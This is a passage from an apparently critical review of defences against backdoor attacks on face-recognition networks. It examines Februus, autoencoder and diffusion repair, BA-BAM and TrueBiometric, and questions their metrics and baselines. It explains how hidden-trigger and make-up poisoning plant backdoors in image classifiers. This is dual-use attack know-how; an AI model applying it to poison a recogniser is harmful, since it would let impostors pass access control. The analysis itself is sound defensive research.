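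Results for individual triggers differed somewhat from the averages. With the larger autoencoder, recovery accuracy was 93.5% for one icon and 87.0% for another. The label score also accounted for most of the recovery on faces. For the harder icon, it recovered 87.3% of the images on its own, compared with 52.9% for the image score alone. Sun and colleagues note that reconstructions of VGGFace2 pictures can differ considerably from the originals even without a trigger, which would make the image score less informative. Adding the image score to the label score still raised clean accuracy by about two points.

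### Why repair can be worse for clean faces

With Februus, clean accuracy fell by 30 points in this retest, while Doan and colleagues had measured a fall of 0.07. Even on a VGG-16 network, the type used in the original test, clean accuracy fell from 91.5% to 81.3%, and recovery accuracy was only 75.6%.

With Februus, recognition accuracy on the ResNet50 was much higher for triggered faces (89.5%) than for clean ones (65.5%). This is probably because Februus cuts out the region its heat map highlights, and the heat map always highlights something. When a trigger is present, Februus cuts out the trigger and leaves the face alone, but on a clean face it cuts out the features that identify the person. With the smaller autoencoder, the difference was slight but in the same direction.

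The retest does not straightforwardly refute the original result, because Sun and colleagues were promoting a competing method, used different triggers and replaced GradCAM with later versions of it. They also tried three thresholds and kept the one with the best sum of clean and recovery accuracy. The original rule allows a loss of less than two points on clean photographs, so it would have ruled out a setting that lowered clean accuracy by 30 points. A higher threshold would have protected more clean faces but probably left more triggers in place. Either way, the original result does not automatically hold for another recogniser, so a defender has to measure clean accuracy again for each one.

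### Measuring the repair itself

Recovery accuracy does not show whether the program found the trigger or what it did to the face. Researchers can measure these separately with region overlap and identity similarity, but neither Doan and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues report these metrics for their face tests.

**Overlap with the real trigger.** If A is the region the program removed and B is the trigger, intersection over union is

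IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the area they share divided by the area they cover together. A perfect match scores 1. This works poorly for small triggers and coarse grids. The autoencoder's squares are 16 pixels wide, so a 15 × 15 icon that straddles four of them forces the program to rebuild 1,024 pixels to remove 225. The IoU is then 0.22 even though the whole trigger is gone.

A high IoU can also be misleading. If the program removes 80% of a pair of sunglasses and nothing else, the IoU is 0.8, but the remaining rim may still activate the backdoor. This doesn't always happen. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a picture of a dog, part of the trigger survived and the classifier still gave the right answer. Reporting the share of the trigger removed and the share of the face removed separately is more informative. For a trigger over the eyes, both shares should be high, because removing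 the trigger also removes some of the most useful parts of the face, which the IoU cannot show.

**Distance from the untouched original.** When researchers add a trigger digitally, they still have the picture without it and can compare the repair with that. A common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared difference between pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. Higher is better. But suppose a 15 × 15 icon changes the pixels it covers by 100 levels each and a program leaves it in place. The "repaired" picture has a PSNR of 31.6 decibels. A picture with the icon removed and every pixel off by 10 levels scores 28.1. The picture that still contains the trigger gets the better score.

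The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows instead of single pixels, and equals 1 for identical pictures. It has the same weakness because, as Yu and colleagues explain, a repair can stay very close to its input when it has missed the trigger. For the blended cartoon triggers, they measured an average SSIM of 0.92 for the masked autoencoder and 0.56 for their own method, even though their method recovered far more images on all three of their datasets.

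Pixel measures also give little weight to small changes in a face that matter a great deal, such as the shape of an eyelid. When the trigger is a real pair of sunglasses, these measures require a matching photograph taken without the sunglasses, and even then the pose and light will differ slightly.

**Identity similarity.** A separate recogniser with no backdoor can compare the embeddings of the repaired face and the original. This is closer to what matters, but it measures whether the identity survived, not whether the trigger is gone. A small icon has little effect on a clean recogniser, so an unrepaired picture would score very well. Comparing the repaired face with its own source photograph is also too easy, because the hair, pose and background all match. A different photograph of the same person is a fairer test, preferably at a threshold with a stated false match rate.

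If sunglasses hide the eyes, a generator has to guess what they look like from other faces. The eyes it draws may look natural but match no real person's. A second recogniser may still accept the face because of the nose and jaw, so evaluators should compare its score with the score for the same picture with the eyes covered. If the generated eyes don't raise the score, the generator has made the picture look better without making the person easier to identify.

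The VGGFace2 tests provide little evidence about large triggers on the face, since the icons were tiny and the flags were not on the face. The best evidence comes from traffic signs. When Doan and colleagues enlarged a pasted note to cover a quarter of the sign, the attack success rate after repair was still only 1.93%, but recovery accuracy fell to 80.61%.

### Triggers spread over the whole image

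Both methods find and replace a limited region of the image, so neither can properly remove a trigger that covers all of it. The masked autoencoder rebuilds at most a quarter of the image, and Sun and colleagues state that they designed it for local triggers. The trigger in their "Blended" attack on VGGFace2 was also local, a 15 × 15 patch of noise in the corner. When Yu and colleagues blended a faint cartoon cat over the whole of each small CIFAR-10 image, the masked autoencoder left ASR at 97.00% and recovered 2.80% of the images.

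Diffusion models learn to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. A diffusion-based purifier adds some noise to the whole image, which should obscure a faint trigger, and then runs the model to remove the noise. It has to add enough noise to remove the trigger without erasing the details that distinguish one face from another. Sun and colleagues tried an early purifier of this kind, DiffPure, on VGGFace2. It changed facial expressions and features, which they suggest is why its clean accuracy was low. Across their datasets, it also often failed to remove visible patches.

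Newer diffusion methods do better on images of objects, though not reliably. Yu and colleagues blended random noise over whole images and tested two earlier purifiers, DataElixir and SampDetox. Both reduced ASR to below 1% on CIFAR-10, but left it at about 97% and 98% on the larger Imagenette pictures. Their own method, SemPurify, reduced ASR on Imagenette to 0.28% and recovered 82.64% of the images. It extracts a numerical description of the picture and a list of tags, such as "church" and "cloudy", then blurs the picture and uses the description and tags to guide a text-to-image diffusion model in restoring it.

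How well this would work on faces is uncertain. Tags such as "man" and "smile" fit millions of people, so the model would have to recover the identity from the numerical description and the blurred picture. If the trigger is a pair of sunglasses, the tags may include "sunglasses" and cause the model to draw them again.

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) uses diffusion more selectively. Its program divides an image into segments, replaces them one at a time, and then removes all those whose replacement changed the classifier's prediction. On ten classes of ImageNet photographs, this cut the average ASR from 78.45% to 5.06% and clean accuracy from 81.58% to 76.81%. To avoid deleting the main object, the program never replaces a segment larger than a quarter of the image. That rule would not protect a person's eyes, which are much smaller, and replacing them could easily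 change the predicted identity.

They also measure the share of clean pictures that the repair visibly damages, which was between 1.0% and 1.6% near their chosen setting. On faces, this measure would leave out the worst errors, because the repair could give a person the wrong eyes without leaving any visible damage.

Neither 2026 study tested on face images, but Wahida and colleagues did in 2025. Their method corrects flagged images by adding optimised noise instead of redrawing them.

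## BA-BAM and noise added to suspect training images on LFW

In 2022, Zelenkova and colleagues published BA-BAM (Biometric Authentication – Backdoor Attack Mitigation), which adds noise to suspicious face images and shares authors with the later defence by Wahida and colleagues. A classifier flags suspected poisoned images in the training data, a program adds noise to them, and the recogniser then trains on all the images, including the noisy ones. According to Zelenkova and colleagues, this cut ASR to at most 20% and lowered accuracy by at most 2.4%. The networks and the attack are now dated, but the study also measures how often a clean recogniser mistakes the attacker for the target, which matters for any ASR.

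### Poisoned images that do not contain the trigger

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) introduced the attack that BA-BAM defends against. Its poisoned images are correctly labelled and don't show the trigger, unlike those in the sunglasses attack by Chen and colleagues, which show the trigger and have the wrong label. To make each image, the attacker slightly changes the pixels of a photograph of the target. A person still sees the target, but the network's later layers respond much as they would to the source (the person who will eventually wear the trigger) wearing the trigger. Training on these images teaches the network to give the target's name to that kind of response. The trigger first appears when the source wears it in front of the camera.

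Saha and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of ImageNet categories, such as coffeepots and Scottish deerhounds. They added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones of the target category, and ASR averaged 56.3% over ten random pairs. The spectral signatures method of Tran and colleagues detected none of the 100 poisoned images for eight of the pairs, and 55 and 8 for the other two. Saha and colleagues think the method failed because the network's responses to poisoned and clean images of the target were not clearly separated.

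### Training a classifier to find the poison

BA-BAM instead uses a VGG16 network trained on poisoned and clean images. Zelenkova and colleagues trained one version on CelebA, with about half of its faces poisoned, and another on Tiny ImageNet, with 50,000 poisoned and 50,000 clean pictures of general subjects. They tested both versions on the LFW images for two recognisers, one that only distinguishes George W. Bush's face from other faces and one that distinguishes among 12 people.

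| Classifier trained on | Accuracy, two-class data (372 poisoned, 644 clean) | Accuracy, 12-person data (372 poisoned, 1,042 clean) |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 99.99% | 99.79% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.31% | 99.15% |

The lowest accuracy corresponds to 12 errors in 1,414 images. The highest presumably corresponds to no errors, since one error in 1,016 images would give 99.90%. Training on general pictures led to only a few more errors, so the classifier seems to detect traces of the poisoning process whatever the picture shows.

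The study does not divide the 12 errors into misses and false alarms, but there are too few for either rate to be high. If all 12 were misses, the detection rate would be 96.8%, and if all were false alarms, the false alarm rate would be 1.2%.

The same method produced all the poisoned images in training and testing, so it is unknown how well the classifier would detect a different attack. A real defender may not know which method the attacker used. *Checkerboard* (2026), for example, describes clean-label poisoning with a fixed pattern calculated from a formula, without the optimisation that Saha and colleagues needed. A classifier that has learned the traces of that optimisation may not recognise the fixed pattern.

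### Noise instead of deletion

Zelenkova and colleagues add random noise to the flagged images rather than delete them. They argue that deletion lowers accuracy, especially on small datasets, whereas a noisy photograph still contains some of the person's features. They draw the noise from the Laplace distribution, in which small changes are the most common and large ones are exponentially rarer.

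The amount of noise depends on how unusual the image is. The program calculates d, the squared distance between the flagged image and the average image with the same label, and divides it by the largest such distance in the class. The noise then has the scale

b = (d / d_max) / ε,

which is also the average size of the change to a pixel value. A smaller ε means more noise. With ε = 0.01, an image at half the maximum distance gets b = 50, a heavy disturbance if pixel values run from 0 to 255. Zelenkova and colleagues chose this ε because ASR fell as they reduced ε to 0.01 but rose again below it.

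They expect the scaling to protect clean images that the classifier flags by mistake, because these should be closer to the average than poisoned ones. This is doubtful for hidden-trigger poisoning. Saha and colleagues kept the change to each pixel below 16 levels out of 255 in their main experiments. If a photograph typically differs from the average by 50 levels per pixel because of pose, light and background, a 16-level change to every pixel that is unrelated to those differences increases the squared distance by only about 10%. So a clean photograph of Bush in profile could easily get more noise than a poisoned one of him facing the camera.

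The experiments also lack the obvious control, a recogniser trained without the flagged images. LFW has hundreds of photographs of Bush, so deleting the flagged ones might have reduced accuracy only slightly.

In a preliminary experiment on the two-class recogniser, Zelenkova and colleagues added noise with ε = 0.5 to every training image of Bush. ASR fell to 0%, but accuracy fell to 50% because the recogniser could no longer tell Bush from the others. They explain that the noise hid his features. The recogniser may also have learned to identify Bush by the noise, since all his training images had it and nobody else's did. It would then classify every photograph without the noise as someone else, including those of Powell with the trigger. BA-BAM therefore adds noise only to images it suspects are poisoned.

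### The LFW test behind the 20% and 2.4%

The test uses the 12 people and 1,560 LFW photographs described earlier. Bush is the target and Colin Powell, with 236 photographs, is the source. For the two-class recogniser, ten of the others supply the "not Bush" photographs. Zelenkova and colleagues used 80% of Powell's photographs, about 189, for poisoning.

That leaves about 47 photographs of Powell for everything else, including testing the trigger. An ASR of 20% on 47 independent images has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. All the images show one man, so the result may not hold for another source or target.

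The source of the two headline figures is not entirely clear. The abstract gives the accuracy loss as 2.4%, but the account of the experiments gives a loss of 2.5% for the two-class recogniser and a gain of 8.2% for the 12-person one, both with ε = 0.01. The paper presents the 20% as a maximum without specifying the recogniser. Zelenkova and colleagues initially added the noise by hand to all the images they knew to be poisoned, which simulates a perfect classifier. The real classifier was over 99% accurate, so this probably makes little difference.

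A more serious problem for anyone repeating the study is that the paper gives two different classes for the poisoned images, "not Bush" in one passage and "Bush" in another. The attack that Saha and colleagues describe requires the "Bush" label.

### Choosing the most vulnerable network

Before testing the defence, Zelenkova and colleagues attacked four types of network. In the frozen versions, they kept the weights learned on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer. In the unfrozen versions, they trained every layer. Judging by the numbers of trainable weights, all the networks were probably two-class recognisers.

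| Network | ASR, frozen | Clean accuracy, frozen | ASR, unfrozen | Clean accuracy, unfrozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100% | 81% | 100% | 93% |
| Inception | 76.4% | 65% | 13.2% | 93% |
| ResNet | 44.8% | 82% | 5.6% | 95% |
| VGG | 29.2% | 84% | 8.0% | 96% |

The later experiments use unfrozen AlexNet because it was accurate and completely vulnerable to the attack. The stated reasons are that a defence's effect is hard to measure on a network the attack barely affects, and that a worst case shows how far the defence can reduce a strong attack. This choice is sensible, because an ASR of 5.6% on 47 photographs means fewer than three successes, and even a perfect defence would change very little.

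But the choice of AlexNet also makes BA-BAM look more necessary than it may have been. Unfrozen ResNet and VGG were more accurate than AlexNet, and their ASR without a defence was well below 20%. On these figures, a company could have gained more by changing its network than by adding BA-BAM.

However, the other networks may look safer than they are. Zelenkova and colleagues reproduced the attack with AlexNet as the feature extractor. If they reused the same poisoned images on the other networks, those images were designed for AlexNet's responses rather than ResNet's. An attacker who knew that the company used ResNet could prepare the images with ResNet.

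Training more layers also changes the responses that the attacker tried to imitate. ASR fell from 49.6% to 35.4% when Saha and colleagues retrained three layers instead of one. The same explanation fits the lower ASR of the unfrozen Inception, ResNet and VGG networks. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found that the success of simpler backdoor attacks also varied with the network and the trigger, so the ASR on one network does not reliably predict the ASR on another.

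AlexNet is the worst case for ASR, but it may not lose the most accuracy when some of its training images are noisy, so other networks could lose more than 2.4%.

### A small loss from a low starting point

The first 12-person recogniser that Zelenkova and colleagues poisoned had an ASR of 100% but a clean accuracy of 42.5%, 8.5 points above the 34% it would get by always answering "Bush". Losing 2.4 points would remove more than a quarter of that margin, which is much more serious than losing 2.4 points from a clean accuracy of 93%.

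Zelenkova and colleagues say they were more interested in exposing the attack than in baseline accuracy, and later switched to unfrozen AlexNet. But they do not state the 12-person recogniser's accuracy before it gained 8.2%. If that accuracy was still 42.5%, the defended recogniser would be right only about half the time.

Accuracy also varied for reasons that had little to do with the defence. It was 93% when 80% of Powell's photographs were used for poisoning, 85% when 50% or 30% were used, and 89% when 15% were used. Since accuracy varied by up to eight points without a steady pattern, a difference of 2.4 points between two trained models could easily be chance.

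Zelenkova and colleagues compare their accuracy loss with worst-case losses of 2.19% for STRIP and 15.8% for RAB, a defence that combines many networks trained on noisy data. Those figures come from handwritten digits and small object images, so they cannot be used to determine which defence would reduce accuracy the least on faces.

### The baseline that every ASR needs

A weak recogniser can have a high ASR without any backdoor. A program that always outputs "Bush" would score 100%. To find out how much of an ASR comes from the attack, researchers need to know how often a clean model labels the same source images as the target when the trigger is absent. Zelenkova and colleagues measured this for Powell.

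| Powell's photographs without the trigger, named as Bush | 12-person recogniser | Two-class recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 21.1% | 30.6% |
| Poisoned model | 25.4% | 31.2% |

Poisoning made little difference when the trigger was absent, so most of these errors are ordinary confusion between two men. The attack therefore accounts for about 79 points of the 100% undefended ASR on the 12-person recogniser and about 69 on the two-class one.

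The baseline also affects how to interpret the 20% that remained after the defence. If that figure comes from the 12-person recogniser, the matching baseline is 21.1%, which is practically equal. If it comes from the two-class recogniser, the baseline is 30.6%, and the defended model confused Powell with Bush less often than a clean one did. In both cases, ordinary confusion could account for the entire 20%, so BA-BAM may have worked better than its headline result suggests.

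It is also possible that the noise made the recogniser less likely to answer "Bush" in general, as it did in the preliminary experiment, and that the backdoor still caused some of the remaining errors. An evaluation can check this by showing the defended recogniser each photograph of Powell with and without the trigger and counting how often it labels only the triggered version as Bush.

For access control, the baseline is more worrying than the 20% figure. A clean recogniser that mistakes a fifth of Powell's photographs for Bush would probably let him in after a few attempts, even without a backdoor.

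The baseline depends on the source and target classes. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) measured how often models trained on correct labels mistook triggered images for the target class. The rate was 0.1% for trucks mistaken for deer and 6.1% for dogs mistaken for cats. The paper concludes that success rates for different pairs are not comparable without this baseline. The same should apply to faces, since some pairs of people look much more alike than others.

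Researchers should also test the triggered images on a clean model, as with the bandanas. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) calls the attack success rate on the clean model "ASR-Baseline". For the small patches that Saha and colleagues used, this rate was 1.3% on random pairs of categories and 5.3% on pairs of dog breeds, compared with 56.3% and 58.1% on the poisoned models. It can be far higher when the attacker optimises the trigger to fool networks in general. In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024), such triggers succeeded 41% to 76% of the time on clean models and 82% to 97% of the time on poisoned ones.

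Zelenkova and colleagues tested the clean models only on photographs without the trigger. In their attack tests, they pasted the trigger patch at random positions on Powell's photographs, where it could cover his eyes or mouth. That might make a clean recogniser more or less likely to mistake him for Bush, so the baseline for triggered photographs could be above or below 21.1% and 30.6%.

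## TrueBiometric and its claim of 100% detection and correction

TrueBiometric, which Wahida and colleagues published in August 2025, also flags suspicious face images and adds noise to them. It calculates the noise separately for each image so that a classifier labels the image correctly, whereas BA-BAM's noise is random. According to the paper, the system "detects and corrects poisoned images with 100% accuracy" without reducing accuracy on clean images. In the test, it flagged all 37 poisoned images but also eight clean ones. The evidence for correction is much weaker, because the procedure is given the correct label in advance, so the test could hardly have failed.

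### Five vision-language models and a vote

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. Wahida's team used five: Grok 3 from xAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, and o4-mini-high and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI. They gave each model every image with the same prompt, which asked it to look for anything that might be a backdoor trigger. A person read each answer and recorded it as "poisoned" or "clean". The system flagged an image if at least three of the five answers were recorded as "poisoned".

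This approach has an advantage over STRIP, activation clustering and spectral signatures, which all depend on how the recogniser responds to an image. A vision-language model uses only the image itself, so it needs neither access to the recogniser nor examples of poisoned images. All five models have since been superseded, and current ones could do better or worse on the same images. The paper states that the code and evaluation scripts will be released on publication, which would settle several of the ambiguities below.

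The prompt tells the model to look for patches and stickers, unnatural lipstick, blush or eyeshadow, hats or glasses that seem digitally inserted, and grainy textures or hidden watermarks. This list covers both kinds of trigger in the test, although under the paper's threat model the defender knows nothing about the trigger. The prompt also targets digital editing. Wenger and colleagues' volunteers wore real sunglasses, which the prompt does not tell a model to flag.

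### The triggers in the test

The test used 100 images each from PubFig, LFW and CIFAR-10, of which 10, 17 and 10 respectively were poisoned. CIFAR-10 contains no faces, so the face results come from 27 poisoned images and 173 clean ones. On PubFig, the attackers were five celebrities, including Daniel Craig and Lucy Liu, and the target was Donald Trump. On LFW, the attacker was George W. Bush and the targets were Jennifer Lopez, Paul Bremer and Tiger Woods.

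One of the two attacks, introduced in *MakeupAttack*, uses make-up as the trigger. A network is trained to copy make-up from a reference photograph onto another face without changing the person's identity. For each poisoned image, the program picks the most suitable photograph from a small set, so the make-up varies from face to face. This variation spreads out the recogniser's responses to the poisoned images and makes them hard to separate from clean ones, and spectral signatures failed to find a usable threshold. The attacker labels the poisoned images with the target's name and refines the make-up against the recogniser during training. With 10% of the training data poisoned, ASR averaged 96.0% on PubFig and 99.8% on VGGFace2 over three networks.

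Wahida's team used a much simpler version that pastes a preset make-up texture onto chosen parts of the face. A fixed texture cannot adapt to each face's lighting or skin tone, so it is probably easier to spot than make-up fitted to the face by a network. Detecting this version does not show that the five models would detect the original attack.

The other attack is the hidden-trigger poisoning of Saha and colleagues, in which the poisoned images do not show the trigger. But the TrueBiometric paper describes the poisoned CIFAR-10 images as "patched", and its appendix lists 12 of the 17 poisoned LFW images under the name "Patch". If the models were given images with a visible patch, they were detecting images that show the trigger, which is far easier than finding the faint pixel changes of real hidden-trigger poisoning.

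The paper is also inconsistent about labels. According to the main text, the poisoned images kept their original labels, but the captions of two illustrations say that they received the target's. The paper also doesn't report an ASR, so readers can't tell whether these few images planted a working backdoor. If the labels were unchanged, the attack may not have worked. In the *MakeupAttack* experiments, two clean-label attacks had average ASRs of only 11.1% and 25.0% on PubFig, even with 10% of the data poisoned.

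### Detection with "poisoned" as the positive class

The appendix gives each model's decision on every image. Each cell below shows how many poisoned images the detector flagged, then how many clean ones.

| Detector | PubFig (10 poisoned, 90 clean) | LFW (17 poisoned, 83 clean) | CIFAR-10 (10 poisoned, 90 clean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 8 caught, 12 false alarms | 17 caught, 17 false alarms | 10 caught, 4 false alarms |
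| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 caught, 35 false alarms | 17 caught, 22 false alarms | 10 caught, 27 false alarms |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 caught, 43 false alarms | 17 caught, 6 false alarms | 0 caught, 0 false alarms |
| o4-mini-high | 10 caught, 1 false alarm | 17 caught, 0 false alarms | 10 caught, 1 false alarm |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 caught, 0 false alarms | 17 caught, 0 false alarms | 10 caught, 2 false alarms |
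| Majority vote | 10 caught, 5 false alarms | 17 caught, 1 false alarm | 10 caught, 2 false alarms |

The vote's scores follow from the last row.

| Score of the majority vote | PubFig | LFW | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 10/10 = 100% | 17/17 = 100% | 10/10 = 100% |
| False alarm rate | 5/90 = 5.6% | 1/83 = 1.2% | 2/90 = 2.2% |
| Precision | 10/15 = 66.7% | 17/18 = 94.4% | 10/12 = 83.3% |
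| "Precision" as the paper reports it | 94.4% | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 99% | 98% |

The paper's precision is higher than the usual definition would give because it counts clean images that pass as "true positives" and clean images that the vote flags as "false positives". Its precision is therefore the share of clean images that passed, or 100% minus the false alarm rate. On PubFig this is 94.4%, even though a third of the flagged images were clean. The paper's recall is the ordinary detection rate, so precision is the only part of its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) that is affected. The paper gives an F1 of 97.1% for PubFig, but with the usual definition of precision the F1 is 80%.

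Claude Sonnet 4's results on CIFAR-10 show that some of these metrics can be misleading. The model flagged no images, so it missed all ten poisoned ones, yet its accuracy was 90% and the paper gives its "precision" as 100%. Precision is actually undefined when no images are flagged. The prompt may have contributed to the failure, since it describes every picture as a face and CIFAR-10 contains 32-pixel-wide images of animals and vehicles. But the other four models found all ten poisoned images with the same prompt.

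### When three weaker models outvote two better ones

On its own, o4-mini-high was more accurate than the vote on all three datasets, with 99% on PubFig, 100% on LFW and 99% on CIFAR-10. GPT-4.1 made no mistakes on faces and matched the vote on CIFAR-10.

All eight of the vote's false alarms were decided three to two. In the six on faces, Grok, Gemini and Claude outvoted the two OpenAI models, which had correctly called the image clean. Voting works best when the models are about equally reliable and make different mistakes, but three of these models raised many false alarms on PubFig, some of them on the same images. If all five models had made mistakes independently at their actual rates, the vote would have flagged about 2.5 clean PubFig images on average, instead of five. This suggests that the models share some mistakes, perhaps because some clean photographs look retouched, but the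 numbers are too small to be sure.

They are also too small to show that a single model is generally better. o4-mini-high was right about eight images that the vote got wrong, and wrong about two that the vote got right. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine, and picking the best of five models after seeing the results makes the comparison even less reliable.

Requiring four votes instead of three would have removed all eight false alarms. It would also have missed one poisoned PubFig image, which only Gemini and the two OpenAI models flagged. This looks like a better rule for a system that screens mostly innocent people, but it would need testing on new images because it is based on results from the same 300.

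### What 37 detections can show

With the exact binomial interval described earlier, a perfect score on ten poisoned images gives a 95% lower bound of 69% on the detection rate. The bound is 80% for the 17 LFW images, 87% for the 27 faces pooled, and 91% for all 37 images pooled.

Pooling assumes that the images are independent trials of the same task, which is doubtful here. The test mixes make-up on faces with patches on tiny pictures of birds. Within each dataset, the poisoned images appear to share one kind of trigger, so a model that detects it once will probably detect it again. To estimate the detection rate for a new trigger, researchers would need to test many different triggers, because ten more faces with the same make-up would add little information.

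The paper does not report how many of the 173 clean faces wear obvious make-up, hats or glasses, nor does it give a separate false alarm rate for those faces. A prompt that mentions lipstick and eyeshadow could plausibly cause more false alarms for people who wear them. The vote flagged 5.6% of the clean PubFig images, which all show celebrities, but only 1.2% of the clean LFW images. We cannot tell from the published counts whether make-up explains the difference.

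### One real trigger in about 350 flags

Across the two face datasets, the vote flagged 6 of 173 clean images (3.5%). If one login in 10,000 carried a trigger and the vote always caught it, the other 9,999 logins would produce about 347 false alarms at that rate. Only about one flag in 350 would be real, a precision of 0.3%. Precision was higher on PubFig, at 66.7%, because one test image in ten was poisoned.

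The 95% interval for the false alarm rate runs from about 1.3% to 7.4%, so the share of flags that are real could be anywhere from one in 130 to one in 740. Even GPT-4.1, which flagged none of the 173 clean faces, could still have a true false alarm rate as high as 1.7% by the rule of three, or about 170 false alarms for every real trigger.

Screening training data has the same problem. Chen and colleagues planted their sunglasses backdoor with 57 poisoned images among about 600,000 video frames. At a false alarm rate of 3.5%, the vote would flag nearly 21,000 clean frames along with the 57 poisoned ones. Screening all the frames would also take three million model queries, and a person would have to read every answer if the system were run the way Wahida's team ran it.

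According to the TrueBiometric paper, the correction step deals with false alarms by letting through people whom the vote has flagged by mistake. Whether it can do this depends on how the correction works.

### Correction by projected gradient descent

Wahida and colleagues first asked the vision-language models to redraw the flagged images without the trigger, but most of the models refused or returned wrong faces. They then used projected gradient descent instead, a method that researchers normally use to attack image classifiers. It makes many small changes to an image's pixels, each chosen to bring the classifier's output closer to a given label.

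For a classifier f and an image x with label y, the gradient of the loss L(f(x), y) shows, for every pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would lower the loss. The program moves each pixel by a fixed step α in the helpful direction:

x ← x − α · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

It then "projects" the result, pulling back any pixel that has moved more than a budget ε from its original value or left the valid range from 0 to 1.

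TrueBiometric does this twice. The first run has a budget of 1, the full range of a pixel, so it is practically unlimited. The program then sets the budget for the second run 5% above the largest change the first run made to any pixel in any image. The second run produces the corrected images. Both runs allow 200 steps.

| | PubFig | LFW | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change in the first run | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
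| Budget for the second run | 0.546 | 0.6615 | 0.189 |
| Average over images of the largest pixel change | 0.2233 | 0.3333 | 0.0913 |

An image counts as recovered if the classifier gives it the label y at the end. By this criterion, the program recovered every poisoned image in all three datasets.

### Why success is close to guaranteed

The program adjusts the image to make the classifier more confident of the label y, and the correction counts as a success if the same classifier then outputs y. The program never locates the trigger, and the loss falls whenever the classifier becomes more confident of y, whether or not the trigger has been removed.

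*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences against images altered to fool a classifier, points out that a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image solid grey. The budgets for both face datasets are larger. On LFW, the program can set every pixel, whatever its original value, to anything between 0.3385 and 0.6615. It could therefore replace a photograph of Bush with one of Tiger Woods at about a third of normal contrast. On PubFig, it could do the same at about a tenth.

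Many small, coordinated changes can alter a classifier's answer while a person still sees the same face, so the program doesn't need to do anything that drastic. Tests of such attacks often use a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. TrueBiometric's budgets for faces are 17 and 21 times as large.

The second run's budget is also more than large enough, since it exceeds the largest change the first run made to any image. For attacks without a limit, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends reporting the amount of distortion, because the success rate should always be 100%. The same reasoning applies to correction. A result of 100% shows that the optimisation worked, and a lower one would have suggested a programming error.

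To their credit, Wahida's team report the distortion. The averages in the last row of the table correspond to 57, 85 and 23 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The paper calls the changes "visually imperceptible", sparse and localised. A few pixels that change by 85 levels might escape notice. But the changes on CIFAR-10 can hardly have been sparse if the team measured them at the pictures' original size. The noise had an average Euclidean size of 4.258 and a largest change of about 0.09, so it must have covered roughly 70% of the pixel values.

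### The true label and the clean classifier

The correction needs two things that a defender is unlikely to have. One is the image's true label, which is what the system is trying to determine at login. Using the recogniser's own answer would only reinforce that answer. In one-to-one verification, the system could use the person's claimed identity, but an impostor could then claim to be an authorised colleague, and the correction would alter the image until it matched.

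Training images have labels, which are correct in a clean-label attack. But in a dirty-label attack, such as the original make-up attack, a poisoned photograph of Craig is labelled as Trump. The program would then "correct" the photograph until the classifier identified Craig as Trump, and record this as a success.

The other requirement is a classifier trained only on clean data. Under the threat model, the defender has no verified clean dataset, so it is unclear where this classifier would come from. The defender could train it on the images that pass the vote, but it would then be clean only if the vote had missed too few poisoned images to plant a backdoor, and ten detections out of ten do not guarantee that.

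A defender who had a clean classifier could deploy it instead of the backdoored recogniser, because it has never learned to associate the trigger with the target. For the same reason, it is the wrong classifier for measuring whether a correction works. If it misidentifies a face with a patch, the patch may have covered something important or the face may be hard to recognise, but no backdoor is responsible. The backdoored recogniser is the model that matters, and the recovery test does not show whether it still identifies the corrected image as the target.

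### What the theorem and the clean-image check establish

The paper supports the correction with a theorem. Let xᶜ be the clean image and xᵖ the same image with a trigger δ added to it, and suppose that the classifier gives xᶜ the right label y. If no pixel of the trigger is larger than the budget ε, then there is a change δ* within the budget such that

f(xᵖ + δ*) = y.

The proof takes δ* = −δ. Subtracting the trigger restores the clean image, which the classifier gets right by assumption.

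The theorem is correct apart from small technicalities, but it only shows that a suitable correction exists, because the original photograph is among the images the program is allowed to produce. It does not show that the program will find that photograph, or that an image with the right label will resemble it. The same argument would also "guarantee" correction to a wrong name if a picture of the wrong person lay within the budget.

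A second part of the theorem, about the search, assumes that every image sufficiently close to the clean image also gets the right label, so the search succeeds if it comes that close. It remains open whether the search ever does. Under further conditions, the theorem shows that the search settles at points where no small change would lower the loss, but these points can be far from the clean image. The convergence argument also applies to ordinary gradient descent, in which the steps shrink as the gradient does. The published algorithm uses only the sign of the gradient, so its steps are always the same size.

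Even the first condition, that the budget exceeds the trigger's change to the pixels, may not hold in the experiments. The first run measures how far the program moved the pixels, which may be unrelated to how far the trigger moved them. A white sticker on a black background changes pixels by 1, well above the LFW budget of 0.6615. The researchers made the poisoned images themselves, so they could have measured the triggers directly by comparing each image with its original.

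The paper also describes a check on clean images. Wahida's team applied the correction to a random selection from each dataset and found that the classifier's answers stayed the same and the changes were close to zero. This is reassuring about one possible failure, since a procedure that damaged ordinary photographs would be useless. But it follows almost automatically from the way they describe the program, which changes an image until the classifier gives the right label. If the classifier is right to begin with, there is nothing to do. (The published pseudocode has no such stopping rule, and without one, near-zero changes would be surprising, because every step moves the pixels by the same amount however small the gradient is.)

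The stopping rule can also leave the trigger in an image. If the clean classifier recognises the person despite the trigger, the program does not change the image. The image would then count as recovered, even though the backdoored recogniser would still identify the person as the target.

### Tests that the correction could fail

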